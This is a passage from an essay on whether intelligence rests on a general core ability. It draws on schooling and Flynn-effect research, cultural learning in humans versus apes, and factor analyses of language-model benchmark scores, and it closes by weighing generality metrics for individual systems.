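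(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5²) = 0.125

If years of education have a standard deviation of 2.5, this looks like a gain of 0.125 × 15 ÷ 2.5 = 0.75 IQ points per year of education, although nobody has gained anything.

Changes in the law avoid this problem. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but at different times in different districts. Young men from the districts that had already changed scored about 3.7 points higher on the army's intelligence test for each extra year. Across all studies of this kind, the gains were no smaller among people in their seventies than among 18-year-olds. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genes associated with staying in education as a kind of natural experiment and estimated a similar gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year. This genetic evidence is weaker because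 some of those genes may also affect intelligence directly.

So schooling probably raises test scores by a couple of points a year. This is compatible with the failure of brain training. If a school year of about a thousand hours raises IQ by two points, ten hours of school would raise it by 0.02 points, which no experiment could detect.

It is harder to say whether schooling raises the general factor, *g*, or only scores on particular tests. If it raised *g*, scores on every test should improve in proportion to the test's loading on *g*, so a test with a loading of 0.8 would gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. Ritchie, Bates and Deary checked this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), using data from 1,091 Scots. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all took ten tests at about 70. A model in which schooling affected only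 particular tests fitted the later scores better than models in which it affected *g*.

According to this model, an extra year of school raised people's scores for remembering a story by about 2 points on the IQ scale, and their scores on most of the other tests it affected by between 1 and 2 points. It had no effect on three tests of working memory, such as repeating digits backwards. But all the models fitted reasonably well, so the evidence against an effect on *g* is not overwhelming. Ritchie and colleagues also had only one childhood test to control for, and they acknowledge that an effect on *g* might have faded over nearly 60 years.

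The benefits also extended to tests of skills that few schools teach, such as solving matrix puzzles and copying patterns with blocks. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils may learn strategies that also help with reasoning, or that school may demand more memory and reasoning than work does. The first explanation fits the learned-procedures view well, but only if someone can identify the strategies.

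### The Flynn effect

One candidate comes from the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, called the Flynn effect after James Flynn. According to *Smarter yes, Smarter no* (Feng, 2021), a student's review of the research, average scores have risen by 9 to 15 points every 30 years since 1948, though more slowly towards the end of the century. Even at the low end of that range, 3 points per decade, an average person in 1950 would score 85 by the standards of 2000, lower than about 84% of people that year. Genes cannot change that fast, and it is hard to believe that most people two generations ago were so much less intelligent.

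Between 1948 and 2002, Americans' scores rose most on Raven's matrices and much less on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. This counts against the view that Raven's matrices measure a fluid ability that owes little to learning. Flynn proposed that earlier generations were just as good at thinking about concrete situations, but had less practice at sorting things into abstract categories and reasoning about hypothetical cases.

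Flynn's favourite illustration was the interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria showed villagers pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which one did not belong. An illiterate peasant named Rakmat said they all belonged together, since the saw and the hatchet would be useless without the log. When Luria told him that another man had left out the log, Rakmat said the man must have plenty of firewood.

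Luria also told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One replied that he had seen only a black bear and did not talk about things he hadn't seen. Yet young people from the same region with only a year or two of schooling easily grouped objects by category. Such a rapid change looks more like learning a habit than becoming more intelligent.

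An obvious weakness of the interviews is that the villagers may have known how to sort by category but thought it was silly. The American psychologist Joseph Glick later saw this in Liberia, where Kpelle farmers put a knife with an orange because a knife cuts oranges, and said that a wise man would do the same. When he asked how a fool would do it, they put the tools in one pile and the food in another. This still supports the idea of a habit, because schooling may teach people when to use categories even if they already know how.

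A habit of this kind could help with many tasks that have nothing else in common. Transfer from school lessons to matrix puzzles would then be far in subject matter but near in procedure. But researchers can always invent a common procedure after they find transfer. To test this explanation, they would have to specify the habit beforehand, as Singley and Anderson did with their rules, and show that people who learn it improve only on the puzzles that use it.

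Habits probably explain only part of the Flynn effect. Scores on developmental tests have also risen among babies, who have not learned to classify anything at school, and some psychologists attribute this to better nutrition. It is also unclear whether *g* itself has risen. Ritchie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found larger gains on tests with lower loadings on *g*, although Raven's matrices are a conspicuous exception, with high loadings and very large gains.

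### An ability that practice cannot change

A core ability could help people learn chess, music and algebra without being improved by any of them, just as height helps people play basketball and volleyball but practising these sports makes no one taller. Sala and colleagues suggest that some people excel in several fields because they learn faster, not because their skills transfer. The absence of far transfer is therefore what a believer in a fixed core ability should expect.

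A better test of a core ability would be to compare how fast people learn unrelated skills. Researchers could invent ten skills that share as few procedures as possible, teach them to several hundred people with no relevant knowledge, and record how fast each person learns each one. If the learning speeds were unrelated even after correction for measurement error, there would be nothing for a core ability to explain. If people who learned one skill quickly also tended to learn the others quickly, researchers would still have to rule out general study habits as the cause.

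If long training in one field produced lasting gains in others that used none of the same procedures, people who believe in a fixed ability would also have to accept that it can change, especially if the gains were largest on the tests with the highest loadings on *g*. Learned procedures would be just as hard to reconcile with the result. But the gains might be small, and most training experiments have only about 20 people in each group, too few to detect a small effect reliably. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 175 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a benefit of 0.1 would require nine times as many, or nearly 1,600.

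## What separates humans from other apes

Yudkowsky thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is stronger evidence for a core ability than *g* is, since *g* only describes differences among people. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, and he thinks they do something that helps with problems of every kind.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that humans have spread over nearly all the land on Earth because they are unusually good at learning from each other, so that useful techniques build up over generations. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they don't think anyone is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

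### Lost explorers and lost kayaks

Winter temperatures on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there made parkas from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees to burn, so they lit and heated their snow houses by burning seal fat in stone lamps. To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes in the ice, hung a bit of down over the opening and stood still, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

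In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Netsilik Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

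The comparison is not quite fair, because Amundsen had only six companions to feed. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example, since they already knew the Arctic well. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. People remembered them but couldn't work out how to make them. Their numbers fell until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The population then grew again.

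A small group of capable people needed the kayak for about 40 years and did not reinvent it. This is good evidence that intelligence alone does not explain human success, but it doesn't show that a less intelligent animal could have learned to make a kayak from the visitors.

### Recipes that work for unknown reasons

People often don't know why their techniques work, which suggests that they didn't reason their way to them. Cooks in the Americas have traditionally put chillies in meat dishes, and Boyd and colleagues think this probably protected people from germs in the meat. Chillies burn because they contain capsaicin, which the plants evolved to stop mammals from eating them. Babies and other primates dislike the burn, and attempts to train rats to enjoy it have failed. But a child who sees adults enjoying chillies learns to enjoy them too, and later cooks the same dishes and gets the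 protection without needing to know about germs.

It is hard to prove that this protection is why the recipes spread, because people may like the taste. The evidence is better for food taboos in Fiji. Many sea creatures that Fijians eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous during pregnancy. Taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat these species, which reduces fish poisoning. Women in the same community follow the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them, and they seem to have learned the taboos mainly from women with high standing.

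### How copying can lead to improvement

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying would not make a population better at adapting if all it did was save effort. Suppose a good hunting method is worth 10 units of food and takes effort worth 4 units to work out, so people who work it out themselves gain 6. While copiers are rare, they gain nearly 10. As copying spreads, more people copy from other copiers, and some of the methods they learn are out of date because the animals have moved. If an outdated method is worth nothing, copying will keep spreading until only 60% of copied methods still work. Copiers then also gain 6 on average, so the population is no better off than if nobody copied.

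Copying has to do something more to raise the average. People may work things out for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard. Each generation may also start from the previous one's best bow and improve it slightly, which is much easier than designing a good bow from nothing. People can also copy whoever is most successful. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours, you might copy its thickness, its taper and the way he has plaited the sinew on its back. Even if only the plaiting matters, you will have copied it. Boyd and colleagues argue that this process can produce complex tools even if nobody involved has any intelligence beyond the ability to tell good teachers from bad.

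Their own example of an invention, the kayak rudder, took more than luck and copying. Hunters in West Greenland couldn't shoot from kayaks because the boat veered off course when they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fastened a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder on a European ship, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and hid their crude rudders under the water out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders worked, and other hunters improved them over the next 50 years. The invention also depended on Reimer, who identified the problem and borrowed a solution from a very different kind of boat.

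### The same tests for children and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children who could talk but were years away from school. Each child or ape spent three to five hours in total on 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other minds. The table gives the overall results and some of the individual tasks.

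| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward after its hiding place moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using noise to tell where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
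| Using someone's cues to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks but about twice as well on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, not just greater general intelligence. On this view, children use these skills to learn everything else, including mathematics.

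The pattern is less neat than the averages make it look. Learning from a demonstration was tested in only three trials, but it makes up a third of the social score and accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees. The children also did better on all three tests of cause and effect that didn't involve handling a tool. Their overall score on causes was only level with the chimpanzees' because they did so badly with the stick, which each of them tried once. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead have a special ability to understand hidden causes, such as a hidden reward that rattles or another person's intentions. That would be a more general ability than social learning.

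The difference in age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children still had most of their mental growth ahead of them. A toddler who already matches a mature chimpanzee at physical tasks may simply be learning faster. Herrmann and colleagues would say she learns faster because other people teach her. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare how quickly children and apes learn something new without help.

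### The puzzle box

In 2012, Dean, Kendal and colleagues directly tested whether techniques build up within a group. For *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, they designed a box with three stages, each of which required completing the one before. Sliding a door revealed a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The apes and monkeys received carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children received increasingly attractive stickers.

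| Group | Time with the box | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 children aged three and four, in 8 groups | 2.5 hours per group | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees, in 4 groups | 30 hours per group | 1 |
| 1 group of about 20 capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | 0 |

In four other groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve every stage of the box, but this hardly helped the rest. The children talked each other through the problem ("push that button there"), copied each other and gave away 215 of the stickers they won. None of the chimpanzees or monkeys voluntarily gave away food. None of the 11 children who had no such help and copied little reached the last stage, but 15 of the other 24 did. Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity allow human culture to accumulate.

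The primatologist Victoria Horner was not convinced that chimpanzees lack these abilities. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, she said that chimpanzees can imitate and be generous, and may even teach each other to crack nuts. She also wondered whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets.

A more serious problem is that the unsuccessful children in the first study may have been uninterested in the box rather than held back by a lack of teaching. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later gave the same box to 35 children of about the same age, but tested each child alone for 20 minutes (*Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, 2020). They found that children could reach the final stage without any help.

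Reindl and colleagues argue that the conclusion depends on what "cumulative culture" means. If it means any gradual improvement through copying and invention, the children in the first study had it. If it means producing something no individual could invent alone, as with the kayak, the box was too easy to test it. The result also weakens the box as evidence for the cultural account, because a child who can solve it alone in 20 minutes has an advantage over most chimpanzees that doesn't come from copying.

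### General factors in other animals

Researchers can look for a general factor in animals as Spearman did in schoolboys, by giving many members of one species the same set of tasks. They have reported such factors in mice and several other species, though often with few tasks and small samples. Even weak correlations can look impressive when researchers use principal component analysis, a common method of summarising scores. Suppose that mice attempt five tasks and that scores on every pair of tasks correlate at only 0.2. The first component will account for 36% of the variance, but it would account for 20% even if the tasks were unrelated.

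In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues proposed that cultural learning best explains how general intelligence evolved. Herrmann and colleagues had concluded almost the opposite, treating culture and general intelligence as rival explanations. Both could matter if animals that learn from others benefit more from a brain that learns well in general.

In *Domains of generality*, Buskell (2017) objects that Burkart and colleagues use "general intelligence" in several senses that are not equivalent. Even confusing a trait with a capacity can lead to a mistaken conclusion. Mice that are good at one maze may also be good at recognising smells, which would give mice a general factor, but the best mouse might still be able to learn very little. So a general factor in mice does not show that they have a weaker version of whatever lets humans do science.

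### More knowledge or a new algorithm?

In the comments on his post about general intelligence, Ruthenis debated a reader who thought that humans and many other animals learn in basically the same way. Animals also remember what happens to them, pursue goals and try different strategies. The reader argued that humans pull ahead because language and culture let them collect far more concepts and strategies for the same mental machinery to use. If culture is enough to explain the gap, it is simpler to assume that humans have no new algorithm.

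Ruthenis replied that an animal usually learns what something is and what to do about it at the same time, as when it tries an unfamiliar fruit and likes or dislikes the taste. A person can learn from a description. If you had forgotten tic-tac-toe and someone told you the rules, you could work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a game. Ruthenis thinks this requires a planning algorithm that can use any new concept, and that language would be of little use without one, so he expects a species to have both language and the algorithm or neither.

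The reader answered that nobody can tell an animal the rules of a game, so its failure to plan from a description may only show that it lacks language. Computers have also been Turing-complete for decades, and combining them with planning programs produced no sudden leap. Ruthenis conceded that animals might have a weak form of his algorithm. If so, under both theories animals have the basic machinery and humans have much more for it to work on.

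Another participant asked why many other species haven't developed a culture like that of early humans if language needs no new mental ability. One suggestion was that human hands are unusually good with tools, so humans had more to gain from learning techniques. That may explain why dolphins have no technology, but it works less well for chimpanzees, which already use sticks and stones.

Apes that grow up with people offer a partial test of whether access to human culture is enough for them to master language. Kanzi, a bonobo at an American research centre, learned to communicate with hundreds of symbols and understood many spoken requests, but never came close to an ordinary adult's command of language. He evidently lacked something besides access to culture, perhaps a general ability to learn or perhaps only the human drive to imitate.

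### Could a chimpanzee learn to read?

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the cultural account almost to its limit. It claims that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that humans do cleverer things only because they constantly imitate what others have already discovered. It argues that a Roman citizen was no less intelligent than we are but would never have invented our numerals, and that a child who grew up without human company would not invent a hand axe, even with an IQ of 200. It says humans were the first species to develop culture only because some species had to be first.

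One estimate, given in reply to a commenter on the essay, suggests that a chimpanzee's brain has enough capacity to read and write well. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and a chimpanzee's has about a third as many. ChatGPT, which reads and writes well, has at most about 1 trillion adjustable numbers. If a connection is worth about as much as one of these numbers, a chimpanzee has more than 30 times the capacity it needs, and we just don't know how to train it.

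But having room for a skill is different from being able to learn it. ChatGPT needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas a child learns to talk from a few years of conversation. If intelligence is partly a matter of how much one can learn from limited experience, this is a large difference between individuals. The essay partly concedes this when it says that human brains grew because culture rewarded those who could absorb more, and that larger networks learn more from the same data. By that reasoning, a human should learn more than a chimpanzee from the same lessons.

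The same objection applies to milder versions of the cultural account. Amundsen learned to live in the Arctic within two winters, from people whose language and way of life were new to him. He had to work out which of their practices mattered and fit what they showed him to what he already knew. Copying sometimes also requires a kind of problem-solving. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (Reindl, Apperly and colleagues, 2017) found that children aged four to six could copy a design without seeing anyone make it, so they had to find a way to build it themselves.

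Defenders of the cultural account can reply that evolution may have improved only social learning. The chimpanzees' scores after a demonstration fit this well. But a mechanism that lets people learn sewing, hunting and algebra from others is very general, even if it needs a teacher. It would do much of what Yudkowsky expects a core ability to do, though it would not explain how anyone solves a problem that no teacher has solved.

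### Who makes the innovations?

Culture can only accumulate if someone occasionally improves on what they copied. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) asked children to build towers. Each child could learn from the one before, but the towers did not improve beyond what children could build on their own. Young children are excellent copiers, so this suggests that copying is not enough for culture to accumulate, though older children or adults might have done better.

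*Limits to Learning* attributes innovation mostly to chance. The ideas behind relativity were already available in Einstein's time, and they happened to come together in his brain. A commenter agreed that Einstein could not have developed relativity a thousand years earlier, but denied that any other educated person of his time could have done so, adding that some people are much better than others at copying and reusing ideas. The author accepted that there are differences but thought they were small, giving the example that John von Neumann, among the cleverest people of the twentieth century, didn't think of putting wheels on his suitcase.

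Henrich emphasises the number of people exchanging ideas. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, he cites research on Pacific islands, where larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. He also cites a rise in innovation in Britain after 1840, when anyone could send a letter for a penny. Both findings fit the view that ideas come from many people in contact with each other.

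But a larger population also contains more exceptional people. If inventive ability follows a bell curve, a community of 1,000 will have one or two people at least three standard deviations above average, and a community of 100,000 will have about 135. Better tools on larger islands could therefore come from more exchange, more gifted inventors or both. The penny post is better evidence for exchange, because it increased contact between people without changing their ability.

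## Whether language models have a general factor

Factor analysis needs only a table of scores, so researchers can apply it to language models as well as to people and mice. Each row of the table is a model, and each column is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for AI. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a general factor will appear. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses this method, calls the analogy with people mathematical rather than cognitive. The calculation is the same, but language models are products that companies keep improving, so their scores may correlate for different reasons than people's scores do.

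### Three factors or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, such as summarising news articles and solving mathematics problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance, and named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models, but a second method that works better with small samples sorted most of the tasks into the same groups.

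Some of the 29 models had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests. These models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). We would not expect these opposite correlations if all the scores reflected one ability.

A much larger study found a single dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from the model-sharing website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. All the correlations among 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had planned a statistical model with four narrower factors under the general one, but it gave impossible results. They then tried other statistical models until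 one fit acceptably, with a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading. That narrower factor therefore needs checking on new data, but the high correlations don't depend on it.

Later studies have mostly found a dominant factor too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor was enough to describe model performance, though it notes that Ruan and colleagues had used several principal components in 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. It presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

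The disagreement over the number of factors is smaller than it looks. Burnell's three factors correlate at 0.22 to 0.51, so a factor analysis of those three would yield a general factor, as it did with Thurstone's factors.

### How computing power can produce a general factor

Language models differ enormously in their number of weights, the amount of text they learned from and the computing power used to train them. More of any of these tends to raise scores on every test, and that alone can produce a positive manifold, in which scores on all the tests correlate positively.

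Suppose developers teach models four unrelated skills: translating French, playing chess, naming chemicals and writing verse. For each skill, they either buy good training data, which raises the model's score on that skill by 5 points, or don't, which lowers it by 5. They build one model for each of the 16 possible combinations. Across these models, the correlation between any two skills is zero.

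The developers then build all 16 models at three levels of computing power, and each increase raises the average score on every skill by the same amount. If V is the variance of the three averages, the correlation between any two skills across all 48 models is V ÷ (V + 25).

| Models compared | Correlation between any two skills | Variance due to the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models with the same computing power | 0 | 25% |
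| 48 models, with averages of 55, 60 and 65 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 48 models, with averages of 40, 60 and 80 | 0.91 | 94% |

In this example, no model has learned anything in one skill that helps with another, even though the last row looks like overwhelming evidence of a general ability. The factor's single cause is a resource, like the battery in Jensen's analogy of the two motors. The example also shows that a factor looks stronger when researchers include a wider range of models. So even if the general factor accounts for more of the variance among models than among people, that doesn't show that models are more general.

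### Allowing for scale

Burnell's results allow a rough check on how much of the general factor comes from model size. The logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. If size were the only link between these abilities, the correlation between any two of them would be the product of their correlations with size.

| Abilities | Correlation if only size connects them | Actual correlation |
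|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Size could therefore explain most of what the three abilities had in common. With only 29 models, the remainder is too small to distinguish from zero.

Size explains much less in the larger study. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and that tests had an average loading of 0.81 on that factor. If size affects scores only through the general factor, a typical test should correlate with size at about 0.81 × 0.54 = 0.44. Controlling for size would then lower the average correlation between tests only from 0.73 to about 0.67, which is (0.73 − 0.44²) ÷ (1 − 0.44²). But two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text, and Ilić and Gignac did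 not have those amounts for enough models. Size was a better guide to the computing power used in training in Burnell's sample, because the models whose training is public had all learned from fairly similar amounts of text.

Their 591 models were also not independent cases. Many people take a free model, train it a little more and publish the result under a new name. Ilić and Gignac removed models whose names and sizes were too similar, but this can miss versions of the same model with different names. The median model had 7.24 billion weights, almost exactly the size of Mistral 7B, a popular free model, so quite a few were probably based on it. If most of the sample came from a few dozen original models, the evidence is closer to that of a few dozen cases.

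Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to correct for newer models being better at nearly everything. Across 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When he subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date, this fell to 77%, so general progress over time is not the whole explanation. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in computing power, so the 77% still includes some of the effect of scale.

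Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as companies specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Seven models are too few to establish a trend. The later models also had higher scores, and if those scores were more alike, that would have lowered the correlations, as it did among Guilford's university students.

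He finds further evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain after he removes the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24, which he takes to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But with five benchmarks, the average would be about −1/4 even if there were no trade-offs. All five contributed almost equally to the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still correlated at 0.59, so these two hard tests probably have something in common beyond the general factor.

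### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all the same tests, and old benchmarks become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks. The index therefore estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives this formula from an earlier version of the index:

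predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.

A computer program looks for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. For example, two benchmarks might have difficulties of 140 and 160, both with an α of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on the easier one and another that scores 27% on the harder one would both have a capability of 150, though they took no test in common. The scores of other models that took both benchmarks show that the second is harder. The main index now uses a Bayesian version of this method.

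Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because in both cases the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement, by any other measure, as a rise from 140 to 150.

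The formula assumes that each model has a single capability, so it would give every model a number even if there were no general factor. Evidence for a general factor has to come from how well the predicted scores match the real ones, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that they match very well. But they would also match well in the example of the 48 models, where computing power alone accounted for the pattern in the scores. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its correlations between benchmarks, which have a median of 0.73. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

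### One ability or many separate efforts?

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index, and the first component accounted for about half the variance. The second component had borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

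Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models would get much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on all kinds of task, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Anthropic's models are slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

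This evidence is weak, as Epoch AI says, and newer results have not made it much stronger. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern across most generations of Claude, but the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. Anthropic may have started to work harder on mathematics, or skill at programming may have begun to carry over to mathematics.

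Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for, and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. If they do, the factor is more likely to reflect a deep general ability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether their results indicate artificial general intelligence or only "achievement", by which they mean something close to Cattell's crystallised ability. Most of their tests covered subjects such as history, medicine and algebra, but they counted one, HellaSwag, as a test of fluid reasoning. Each HellaSwag question describes an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and the model has to predict what happens next. A model trained on thousands of stories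 about dogs may not need to reason much to answer. Ilić and Gignac admit that none of their tests was a good measure of fluid reasoning.

A general factor would appear in language models' test scores whether it reflected general ability or achievement. English children's exam results also have one, and a model that learns from more text will pick up more history and more algebra. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave the question open, although Krakauer cites them as concluding that the factor reflects achievement.

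In 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving computers IQ tests that experts had written specially for them. At the first level, programmers could add data and algorithms to prepare the machine for the tests. At the second, the machine would have to organise what it needed by itself, and Detterman would count only success at this level as true intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think modern models may partly meet the second standard, because developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But keeping the exact questions out of the training data is not enough to meet that standard if the data contains thousands of similar ones.

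### How models can be uneven and still have a general factor

Language models can have both a strong general factor and the uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, because correlations do not depend on average scores. The models in Ilić and Gignac's study averaged 72% on HellaSwag and only 18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the two tests correlated at 0.58. The correlation would have been the same if every model had scored 10 points lower on GSM8K. Factor analysis therefore cannot detect a weakness that all language models have to the same degree.

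Factor analysis can detect a weakness that only some models have, but such weaknesses can be common even when the general factor is strong. Suppose the general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, nothing else makes their scores correlate, and both sets of scores are put on the IQ scale. The difference between a model's two scores would then have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.25), or about 10.6 points. Roughly a third of models would score at least 10 points higher on one benchmark than on the other.

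### Measuring one system at a time

A general factor describes a population, so it cannot tell us how general any one model is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, offer a measure that can. They separate how capable a system is from how general it is, and call it fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty. Their definitions are:

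Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²), and Γ = 1/S

As in Dhar and colleagues' formula, h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves, and Γ is the system's generality. Ψ is its capability, and S is its spread, which is zero if the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

The table applies these definitions to four invented systems, with difficulties from 0 to 4.

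| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Everything up to difficulty 3 | 3 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only tasks harder than 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

The third system might know half the subjects perfectly and nothing about the rest. The measure detects this without a list of subjects. It also avoids the problem with Dhar and colleagues' formula, which gave a lower score to a model that could do everything another model could and more. By this measure, the first two systems are equally general, and the second is more capable.

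Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to continue or complete series of letters. They calculated the difficulty of each series from the series itself. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most of the people. These programs solved some hard series with regular steps but failed on easier ones that followed another pattern.

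This approach also solves the problem of near-duplicates. Adding a hundred copies of one specialised model could drastically change a factor analysis, but it would not affect any other model's generality. This holds only if difficulty is defined by properties of the tasks themselves. If researchers call a task hard because few models can do it, each model's generality again depends on which other models are included.

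Most tasks that language models do have no agreed measure of difficulty, and the choice of measure can change the result. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one measure of difficulty and 0.11 with another. A language model that can prove theorems but can't read a clock would not be very general if difficulty means how hard people find a task. It might be much more general if difficulty means how much computation the task requires.

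## Whether reasoning can be separated from knowledge in a trained model

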